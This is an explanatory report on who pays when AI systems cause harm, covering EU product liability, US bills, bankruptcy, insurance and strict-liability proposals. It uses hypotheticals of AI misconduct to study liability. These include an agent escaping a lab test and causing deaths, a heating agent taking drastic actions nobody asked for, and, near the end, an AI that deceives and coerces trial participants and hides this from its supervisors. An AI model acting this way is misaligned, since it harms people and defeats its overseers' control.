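The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software however it is supplied, whether as a program on customers' own machines or as a model they reach over the internet. Its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive also covers a free chatbot if a company offers it in the course of business, but it exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

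The preamble also excludes information, which leaves a problem similar to the one in *Garcia*. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot's medical advice, and the patient would answer that the defect was in the software that produced it. The developer's argument would not help if an AI agent caused harm through its actions rather than through what it wrote.

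Suppose a developer sells German households an agent that runs their heating. After an update in 2028, the agent turns off the heating in thousands of homes on a freezing night, and 40 people die. The families have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the deaths. Several presumptions make both easier to prove.

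| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

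Turning off the heating in freezing weather looks like an obvious malfunction, and hypothermia is a typical result. The families' case would be harder if the agent had lowered the temperature by only a few degrees and some residents had then suffered heart attacks. The families would then need the last presumption in the table. According to the preamble, they would not have to explain how the AI system works, or prove that their case is excessively difficult to establish. They would still have to show that a defect, or its link to the deaths, was likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

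A claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to make the developer disclose evidence, including documents the developer would have to compile. Germany has gone further, and its courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and regulators, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A court-appointed expert can examine source code or training data and, at least at first, only the opposing party's lawyers have access to that evidence. In an AI case, a court might be able to order disclosure from the company that hosted the model, though third parties can refuse to reveal their own trade secrets.

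The directive also weakens the defence that a criminal caused the harm. If a hacker had turned off the heating by exploiting a flaw that made the agent less safe than people could expect, the developer would still owe full compensation. The residents' own carelessness, such as ignoring a security update, could reduce the sum.

A household that accepted a $100 liability cap in the developer's terms would lose nothing by it, because the new directive bans contract terms that limit or exclude this liability. Member states can no longer set a ceiling either, which matters particularly in a catastrophe. The 1985 rules let them limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect to 70 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) or more, and Germany set its limit at €85 million.

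### Which losses it leaves out

Only individuals can claim. The directive compensates them for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work.

The directive does not compensate anyone for a purely financial loss. If pipes froze and burst in the heating case, a homeowner could claim for the damage but a hotel company could not. In the report's main example, the directive would cover at most the $1 billion for the 200 deaths, less than 2 per cent of the victims' $60 billion, plus any damage the agent did to people's own devices. The businesses would have to rely on national negligence law.

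Even the families in that example would probably fail, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The developer had not supplied the escaped agent to anyone. The families could reply that the directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and that putting a product into service means its first commercial use in the Union. But they would then have to persuade a court that a laboratory test was commercial use and, if the laboratory was in California, that this use took place in the Union, and both arguments look weak.

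The preamble also protects a manufacturer if someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. A developer could rely on this if a thief took an unreleased model. Relying on it would be harder if an agent escaped on its own, since the protection refers to the act of another person.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The directive does not include force majeure among its defences. The only disaster it excludes is a nuclear accident for which an international convention already provides compensation. The closest equivalent for a developer is the "development risk defence", which applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect.

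The court looks at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not at what the developer knew, so a laboratory could lose the defence because of a paper its engineers had not read. The relevant period continues after the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer that can still send updates has control. A developer that hosts its own model would therefore struggle to rely on what people knew at release if researchers discovered the problem a year later and the developer did nothing.

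As with foreseeability, the result depends on how the court describes the defect. The developer of the heating agent might say that nobody could have predicted this particular reaction to the update. The families would describe the defect as a tendency to take drastic actions nobody asked for, which researchers have documented in many models.

An English judge faced a similar choice in 2001, when patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued under the 1985 rules. Suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus, but at first had no test to show which bags did. The judge held that knowing about the risk was enough to rule out the defence. That decision does not bind EU courts. If they followed it, the defence would cover only kinds of failure that nobody had yet recognised, and developers who publish long lists of possible failures would rarely qualify.

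The preamble also supports the families. Under it, a company that builds a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for any harm this causes. A preamble guides interpretation but does not override the articles, so a developer could still argue that a new kind of behaviour had been undiscoverable, though it would have some difficulty explaining why it sold a product whose behaviour it could not predict.

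Countries may also remove the defence by keeping an existing exclusion or by adopting a new one for specific categories of product on public interest grounds. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering, and Hungary limits it for medicines. The same accident could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

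### Which countries have changed their law

A directive takes effect through national legislation, and many countries are late. At least four have passed their laws. Reed Smith lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by late summer 2026, and Germany published its act in the official gazette on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia in early November, but Reed Smith gives the number and date of Lithuania's act, and Germany's had already been published. When Reed Smith counted, twelve countries, including Germany, had draft legislation, and Spain, Portugal and Greece had made no known public progress.

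Ireland, whose law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with European customers, had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though its government said it would meet the deadline. EU rules usually apply the law of the victim's home country if the manufacturer sold the product there, so Ireland's delay matters less to victims in other countries. A victim in a country that had missed the deadline would have to ask a court to interpret the old national law to fit the directive, or sue the government for its delay, because nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company.

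The start date also leaves many current models under the old law, which did not clearly cover software. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, so the directive does not apply to the original version. But the directive treats a product as new after a substantial modification, such as an update that changes its purpose or increases its risks in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee. Developers change their models so often that most will probably come under the directive soon, though claimants may have to argue about which update brought a model under it.

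Britain may also extend strict product liability to software and AI. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed this on 8 October, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so the law is unlikely to change soon.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue for negligence. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption of a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. The victim would still have had to show fault and prove that the output caused the damage.

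This was less than Parliament had asked for in 2020, when it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. By 2025 Parliament's consumer protection committee considered the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and published the formal notice on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

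The attack on Hugging Face reopened the debate over AI liability. Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*, a Vietnamese news report from Brussels, says that four members of the European Parliament called in September 2026 for an AI Liability Act that would cover harm in unforeseen situations. One of the four was Axel Voss, a German conservative, so the division is not simply between left and right. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Parliament debated the subject on 22 October, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the new act to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act and that Europe needed less regulation.

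Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, blaming the reluctance of national governments and saying that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. His defence is fair for consumers hurt by a product on sale, but not for a factory whose machines an escaped AI agent has wrecked, because the directive excludes businesses and probably laboratory tests.

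The withdrawn proposal would have made it somewhat easier for that factory to prove its case, but it would not have created strict liability or guaranteed compensation for purely financial losses. Van Sparrentak's idea would change more, and Sam Altman appears to support it in part. Stanciuc cites a Politico report that Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

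### Penalties that do not compensate victims

Kokalari's answer also assumes that the AI Act deals with compensation. The act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of that money would go to the victims. People who believe a company has broken the act can complain to a regulator, but the act gives them no general right to sue for damages. Brando Benifei, one of the act's lead negotiators in Parliament, acknowledges that fines may punish an infringement without compensating anyone.

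A breach of the act could still help a claimant under the Product Liability Directive, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective. The rule must protect against the kind of harm the victim suffered. A requirement to test a medical system for errors would probably qualify, but a duty to file documents probably would not. The presumption will also apply to fewer breaches for now, because the EU has delayed a core part of the act.

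The American laws on advanced models work in much the same way. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Employees punished for reporting dangers may sue their employer, but the act gives accident victims no claim. New York's legislature specified that the RAISE Act creates no private right of action. Since the 2026 amendment, its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are far smaller than $60 billion in losses because the legislatures set them to enforce planning and reporting.

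The laws could help victims indirectly. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute designed to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer in the example had promised in its framework to keep dangerous agents off the internet, then connected its test to the internet to save time, the families could argue that it broke SB 53 and that the court should presume it was negligent.

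The developer would again reply that only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and some courts might accept that. Even if they did, the broken promise would be useful evidence of what the developer considered reasonable. A reporting failure would be much less useful, because filing a report late, after the accident, could not have caused the deaths.

These laws also give developers a reason to promise little. If courts use a developer's published framework to judge whether it was careful, its lawyers will prefer a vague one, because a claim to take "appropriate measures" is harder for a claimant to test than a specific promise.

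### Liability shields

A liability shield takes away a claim that victims would otherwise have. Illinois SB 3444 would do so only in a disaster. The bill has stalled in committee, and OpenAI does not support its liability provision. In the example, a developer that met the bill's conditions would defeat the negligence claims of the families and of the businesses with damaged systems. Those plaintiffs would have to prove recklessness, a standard similar to the one customers must meet to defeat a liability cap under New York law.

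The argument for a liability shield is that a developer that has published its safety plans and followed them should not face ruin over one accident. A shield can also encourage disclosure, since developers must publish their plans to qualify. But the Illinois bill does not require developers to carry insurance or contribute to a fund, so victims' families would bear the loss themselves. It also protects a developer that published and followed its safety plan even if the plan was poor.

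The federal RISE Act, which the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect a developer from civil claims over errors in a model that a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used in serving a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical documentation, including the model's known limits, and keep it up to date. The developer would lose the protection for recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct.

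Lummis believes a trained professional who knows a tool's limits should answer for how they use it. This works well when one doctor ignores a warning, but badly if the same hidden flaw misleads 20,000 doctors in a week. The patients would have to sue the doctors, who could fairly say they had used the model as the developer intended, and the company that could have corrected the flaw would owe nothing. The act would not protect the developer in the main example, because no professional was using the escaped agent.

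The first version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence to claims for injury and property damage if a private body approved by the state had certified their model as safe. But developers would have chosen and paid their certifiers, which would have given the certifiers a commercial reason to be lenient.

A state statute that protects developers from liability may not apply to injuries in other states, because courts usually apply the law of the place most closely connected with the injury. For example, an Illinois statute might not affect a claim by a family in Ohio. A developer that wanted protection from liability for a national disaster would need Congress to pass a federal statute.

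### Federal pre-emption

Congress can displace state law (pre-emption), but it has been reluctant to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The idea has since returned several times. In June 2026 two members of the House, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

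Those words would clearly threaten statutes such as SB 53. They would also threaten state bills that impose strict liability on AI developers, and perhaps AB 316, California's ban on the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. Ordinary negligence law is safer because it applies to everyone and does not target AI.

The Supreme Court has drawn fine distinctions between federal statutes that bar common-law claims and those that don't. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine manufacturer for not fitting a propeller guard after a boat's propeller killed his wife. A federal act prevented states from enforcing a different safety "law or regulation". The court held unanimously that this did not bar his claim, because the phrase did not cover the common law of negligence. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where the statute barred different state "requirements" for medical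 devices, the court held that the word covered common-law claims, and the patient lost.

A single noun in the law could therefore decide whether the families of 200 dead people have a claim. If a pre-emption law left the point unclear, the parties would probably litigate it for years before a court considered how the agent had escaped. Congress could avoid this by stating that people keep their ordinary rights to sue, although even then courts sometimes find that a particular claim conflicts with federal law.

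### Bills that would create new claims

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. Individuals and the federal and state attorneys general could sue. The bill would also ban contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. The customer whose contract limited its recovery to $2 million on a $300 million loss could argue that the cap was unreasonable, if its claim fell within the act. States could keep stronger protections.

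Supporters of the bill want to end the argument over whether software is a product, and to give developers a financial reason to design safely. The main objection is that liability could deter companies, particularly small ones that cannot afford to defend a lawsuit, from releasing useful systems. A court also might not apply the bill to claims by victims of an agent that escaped from an internal test, because the bill follows ordinary product liability, which covers things that companies supply to others.

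A newer proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, fits the escape much better. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, announced it in early October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the main federal law against hacking to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Hawley rejects the idea that companies can avoid responsibility for their products after describing them as potentially out of control.

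The bill would seriously threaten the developer in the example, which could be liable without having sold the agent to anyone because it was running the agent itself. The parties would dispute whether its safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence claim. The existing hacking law lets victims sue over damage to their systems, including revenue lost when their service goes down. If the bill used the same remedy, businesses with damaged systems would have a clearer claim than they have now, but that remedy would do less for the families of the dead.

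Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It was still a draft when she released it on 7 October (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, when Durbin retires. But the next Congress will be friendlier to them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November. The party is preparing AI legislation that includes company liability, according to a Reuters report carried by EconoTimes in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

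Those majorities are not enough on their own, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. A liability law would therefore need several Republican votes, which makes Hawley's support more valuable than his one vote suggests.

### What happens if nobody could have foreseen the disaster

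Most of these measures deal with unexpected disasters through tests of knowledge or fault, not through a force majeure clause.

| Measure | Effect of an unforeseeable disaster |
|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | No liability if the developer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, except where national law removes this defence |
| EU AI Act | No fine on the provider of a general-purpose model unless it broke the rules intentionally or negligently |
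| California SB 53 | No duty to plan for the danger, because a "catastrophic risk" has to be foreseeable |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No liability if the developer met the conditions, even if the disaster was foreseeable, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly |
| RISE Act | No liability where a professional used the model and the developer met the conditions and was not reckless |
| AI LEAD Act | Claims over a defective design depend largely on foreseeable risks |
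| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |

The last of these tests would be particularly hard for the developer to pass if, like OpenAI in July 2026, it had been running the agent to measure the agent's hacking ability. The developer could still say that it had not expected an escape, but under the bill as its sponsors describe it, that would matter only in deciding whether the developer's safeguards had been reasonable.

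## When damages exceed what the developer can pay

New liability statutes could give more victims a claim, but they would not increase the developer's ability to pay. In the example, the victims' losses come to $60 billion, while the developer has $20 billion in assets and $500 million of insurance. A defendant that cannot pay in full the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof.

### Why a company that cannot pay takes fewer precautions

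In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause may take up dangerous activities they should avoid, and take too little care once they have started. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no reason to be careful. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

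In his model, *x* is the cost of precautions, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as precautions increase, and *L* is the harm. The best level of precaution for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral company with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. Each reduction in risk is worth less to the company than to society, so it spends too little on precautions, and nothing at all if its assets are small enough.

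The same arithmetic applies to the developer's test. Cutting the test off from the internet would cost $40 million and reduce the chance of an escape from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Suppose the developer could instead halve the chance to 1 in 2,000 by spending $15 million on extra monitoring. In the table, a liable developer is assumed to lose its entire $20 billion if there is an escape.

| Precaution | Cost | Average harm prevented | Average saving to the developer under strict liability | Average saving to the developer under negligence |
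|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the test off from the internet | $40 million | $54 million | $18 million | $20 million |
| Extra monitoring | $15 million | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |

Either precaution would prevent more harm than it costs. Under strict liability, the developer would buy neither, because it would save less than it spent. Under negligence, it would pay for the monitoring if a court would accept that as reasonable care, because a careful developer owes nothing and would avoid the entire $20 million of average liability. Shavell therefore concluded that the problem is milder under negligence. It remains because the developer would still refuse to spend $40 million to save $20 million.

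A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when precautions cost money, which is the opposite of Shavell's conclusion. Shavell had treated care as effort, which does not reduce a company's assets. Spending on precautions does reduce them, but if the company goes bankrupt after an accident, that money would have gone to its creditors anyway. Precautions therefore cost the owners less than they appear to. Most of an AI developer's precautions cost money, so Shavell's preference for negligence may not carry over.

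The model also understates what the owners of a successful developer could lose. Investors expect Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News, and an accident that destroyed the company would destroy that value too. The incentive to skimp on safety is probably stronger at a small developer with a powerful AI model and little money, or at one already close to failure.

Increasing the damages, such as by adding punitive damages, does little once they exceed what the company has. Shavell considers several remedies that do not rely on the company's wealth. A regulator can require a precaution before the activity begins, but it has to know which precaution to require. The threat of prison can influence managers who would otherwise risk only the company's money, but prosecution and imprisonment are expensive for society. Courts can also make a parent company or shareholders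 pay, which reduces the danger if they have money and can control what the company does.

Requiring a minimum level of assets would keep out companies that could never pay, but it might also exclude useful ones. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, imagines a chemical plant whose accidents would cost $100,000 on average but could cost millions. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an operator with less, even if it was willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell acknowledges that compulsory insurance can exclude poorer companies too.

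### How much the victims would receive

If the developer went bankrupt, secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, would normally be paid first from those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy would come next, and most other creditors would share what remained in proportion to what they were owed. Accident victims would usually be in this last group, along with customers and unpaid suppliers.

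The table shows what each of them would receive per dollar owed. It treats the insurance money as available to everyone, although in practice it might go only to claims the policy covers.

| Assumptions | Money available | Claims sharing it | Payment per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the victims claim | $20.5 billion | $60 billion | 34 cents |
| The customer and the compute supplier also claim | $20.5 billion | $61.3 billion | 33 cents |
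| The developer's assets also lose half their value | $10.5 billion | $61.3 billion | 17 cents |
| The supplier also has security for its $1 billion, and the bankruptcy costs $500 million | $9 billion | $60.3 billion | 15 cents |
| The same, but courts reject $40 billion of purely financial losses | $9 billion | $20.3 billion | 44 cents |

A family with a $5 million claim would receive about $1.7 million under the first set of assumptions and $750,000 under the fourth. The family does better in the last row only because businesses with $40 billion of real losses would get nothing.

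Bankruptcy therefore limits the developer's liability even without a contract clause. Shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested, however large the company's debts. Unlike a liability cap, this limit affects people who never agreed to it. It is also much worse for the developer's owners, who may be left with nothing, whereas a cap lets the company keep its profits.

Liability caps in customers' contracts can help bereaved families, and a court that set the caps aside would shift money from those families to businesses. If 1,000 customers each lost $300 million and could claim it all, they would add $300 billion to the victims' $60 billion in claims, and the $20.5 billion available would pay about 6 cents on the dollar. If each customer's claim were capped at $2 million, every claimant would receive about 33 cents on the dollar.

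A developer can also make itself less able to pay. It could borrow $15 billion against its assets and pay it out to shareholders, or run its most dangerous tests in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Courts can sometimes undo such arrangements, but ordinary borrowing and subsidiaries are lawful. A reform could require that accident victims be paid before secured lenders, which would give lenders a reason to ask about safety but would also make borrowing more expensive for even careful developers.

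The largest developers could probably pay for this accident. Anthropic has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than twice the victims' losses, but it also has about $450 billion in cloud computing commitments. If an accident ended its business, its suppliers could claim for the broken contracts. In the worst case, victims and suppliers would claim $510 billion against the $132 billion and receive about 26 cents on the dollar, though the suppliers' claims should be smaller if they could rent the processors to someone else.

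### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia sued after her son's death, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business under court supervision.

Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

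The lawsuits made the company harder to sell. Its investment banker approached 28 possible buyers and partners before the filing, and they consistently treated the litigation and regulatory problems as serious obstacles, according to National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*. A large number of claims can therefore reduce what each injured person recovers, both because more people share the proceeds and because the company's assets sell for less.

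Families allege that Character's chatbots contributed to the suicides of two children and exposed others to bullying and sexualised conversations. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have sued, and 40 state attorneys general took part in the company's first bankruptcy hearing, where their lawyer said the states were negotiating a settlement. Authorities in the United States, Britain, Italy, Russia and Australia are also investigating. The company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

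The January settlements with Garcia's family and four others were neither final nor paid when Character filed for bankruptcy, and the amounts are unknown, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that cites Reuters. The families may have to wait alongside the company's other creditors. The bankruptcy does not automatically resolve their claims against Google, which has far more money. If the settlements fail, those claims could be worth much more than the claims against Character.

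A bankruptcy filing generally stops people from suing the company or collecting money from it. Regulators can often continue a case to protect the public and get a court to order the company to stop a harmful practice, but they cannot collect a fine as easily. A state might therefore get the chatbots changed while the families are still waiting for compensation.

Character also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer would get the technology without most of the liability for past injuries, and the injured would have to claim against the proceeds. In 2003 a federal appeals court approved a similar sale of the airline TWA, which freed the buyer from employees' discrimination claims. The sale order would not protect a buyer from liability for new harm it caused.

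CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the app and business, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence. The combined $44.7 million is about five months of Character's earlier losses, and less than 5 per cent of the $1 billion at which investors valued the company in 2023. Most of that fall presumably reflects a failing business, but it suggests that the assumption that a developer's assets would lose only half their value may be too optimistic.

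The sales still needed a judge's approval in early December. On 3 December the attorneys general opposing them asked for a seven-day delay, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026).

### What insurance would cover

Businesses usually buy several kinds of liability insurance, and each would cover a different part of the damage from an escaped agent.

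| Policy | What it usually covers | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries, and damage to physical property | Lost data |
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransom demands, lost income and privacy claims | Deaths and physical damage |
| Technology errors and omissions | Financial losses from a faulty product or service | Deaths and physical damage |

These policies should still cover most of the losses that AI causes today. If an AI-controlled forklift hits a visitor to a warehouse, a general liability policy that does not mention AI will ordinarily cover the accident as it would any other. If an accountant relies on a model and gives a client bad advice, professional liability insurance can cover the mistake. Insurers call this "silent" cover because the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes losses caused by AI.

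Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several other kinds of policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A developer with such exclusions in its policies could have almost no cover for its main business.

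It is less clear how widely insurers will use AI exclusions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, but AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. A customer can look for an insurer that doesn't exclude AI.

Other insurers sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy could pay if, for example, a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95 to 85 per cent. The insurer assesses the model before covering it. This cover is useful for a company that relies on a chatbot, but it is very different from insuring a developer against liability for 200 deaths.

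The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one source said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims, and OpenAI had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Setting money aside can make it easier to pay victims quickly, but it doesn't increase the total available unless the captive buys cover from other insurers.

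### Why insurers hesitate

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large or too unfamiliar for any one insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" to cover. CBS News, which quotes the passage, also reports that Anthropic acknowledges it may be unable to insure itself adequately.

Insurers set prices based on past losses. They have records of millions of car accidents, but none of an AI accident that killed hundreds of people. AI models also change every few months, so even good records of last year's failures may not predict next year's. An insurer that cannot estimate the risk has to charge a high price, set a low limit or refuse coverage.

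Losses that hit many customers at once are a larger problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million in a year. Claims will average $10 million a year and, if the losses are independent, will almost never exceed $20 million. If all 1,000 businesses rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but $1 billion in a year when the model fails. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from the same AI failure.

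Developers may also want less insurance than their victims need. To cover the full $60 billion at a 1 in 1,000 annual risk, the developer in the example would pay at least $60 million a year. Two-thirds of that premium would cover losses the developer could not pay itself. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk would buy no insurance in this position, and even a cautious one would buy none if its assets were small enough.

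Insurance also reduces the developer's incentive to be careful unless the insurer can check the developer's precautions and set the premium accordingly. Shavell notes that insurers can easily verify that a safety device is installed, but may struggle to judge how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Similarly, an AI developer's insurer could confirm that a test had no internet connection, but would find it much harder to judge whether the staff watching the agents would recognise a warning and stop the test.

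## Proposals for strict liability and punitive damages

If insurers cannot monitor a developer closely enough to keep it careful, a legislature could change what the developer owes after an accident. Several proposals would impose strict liability by statute, so victims would not have to persuade a court that advanced AI is abnormally dangerous. The most ambitious proposal, by Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil, would also make developers pay for disasters that could have happened but did not.

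### What strict liability adds to negligence

A court hearing a negligence claim asks whether the developer took reasonable precautions. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil points out that current law does not treat the decision not to build or release an AI system as one of those precautions. Under strict liability, the developer also has to consider the danger that remains after it has taken every precaution.

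Suppose a developer has done everything a court would expect, but its new model still has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, a sum the developer could pay. Releasing the model now would bring a profit of $60 million. Waiting six months for better safety tools would halve the profit and cut the chance of harm to 1 in 1,000.

| Choice | Profit before damages | Average harm to others | Developer's average result under negligence | Developer's average result under strict liability |
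|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $60 million | $100 million | Gains $60 million | Loses $40 million |
| Wait six months | $30 million | $10 million | Gains $30 million | Gains $20 million |
| Never release | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Under negligence the developer releases the model immediately, because it owes nothing for an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented, whereas under strict liability it waits. Weil described a similar choice in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He wants companies to hold back a model they are not sure is safe until researchers have better ways of seeing how it works.

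Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent new precautions. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that negligence law pushes companies only towards well-established safety practices. That is a serious limitation if, as he says, nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

The other main argument for strict liability is that negligence is hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, calls proving it an "impossible burden" when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. Courts can order developers to hand over their records, so "impossible" is too strong, but searching those records is expensive. Porcaro adds that without strict liability, judges and juries would have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

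All of this assumes that the developer can pay for the harm it causes.

### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil's proposal deals with harm that nobody could pay for. The extreme case is human extinction, but the proposal also covers any disaster that would stop the courts from working or cost more than the developer and its insurers have. In the interview, he put the limit of existing insurance policies at about $10 billion, although his academic paper assumed $1 trillion. He would set the threshold for such harm low at first and let a developer raise it by showing that it could buy more cover.

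Since no court could make a developer pay damages after such a disaster, Weil would have courts impose them earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes these participants ill, and they sue. A system that deceives its supervisors might have done far worse with a more ambitious goal, and Weil thinks the developer should pay for having taken that risk.

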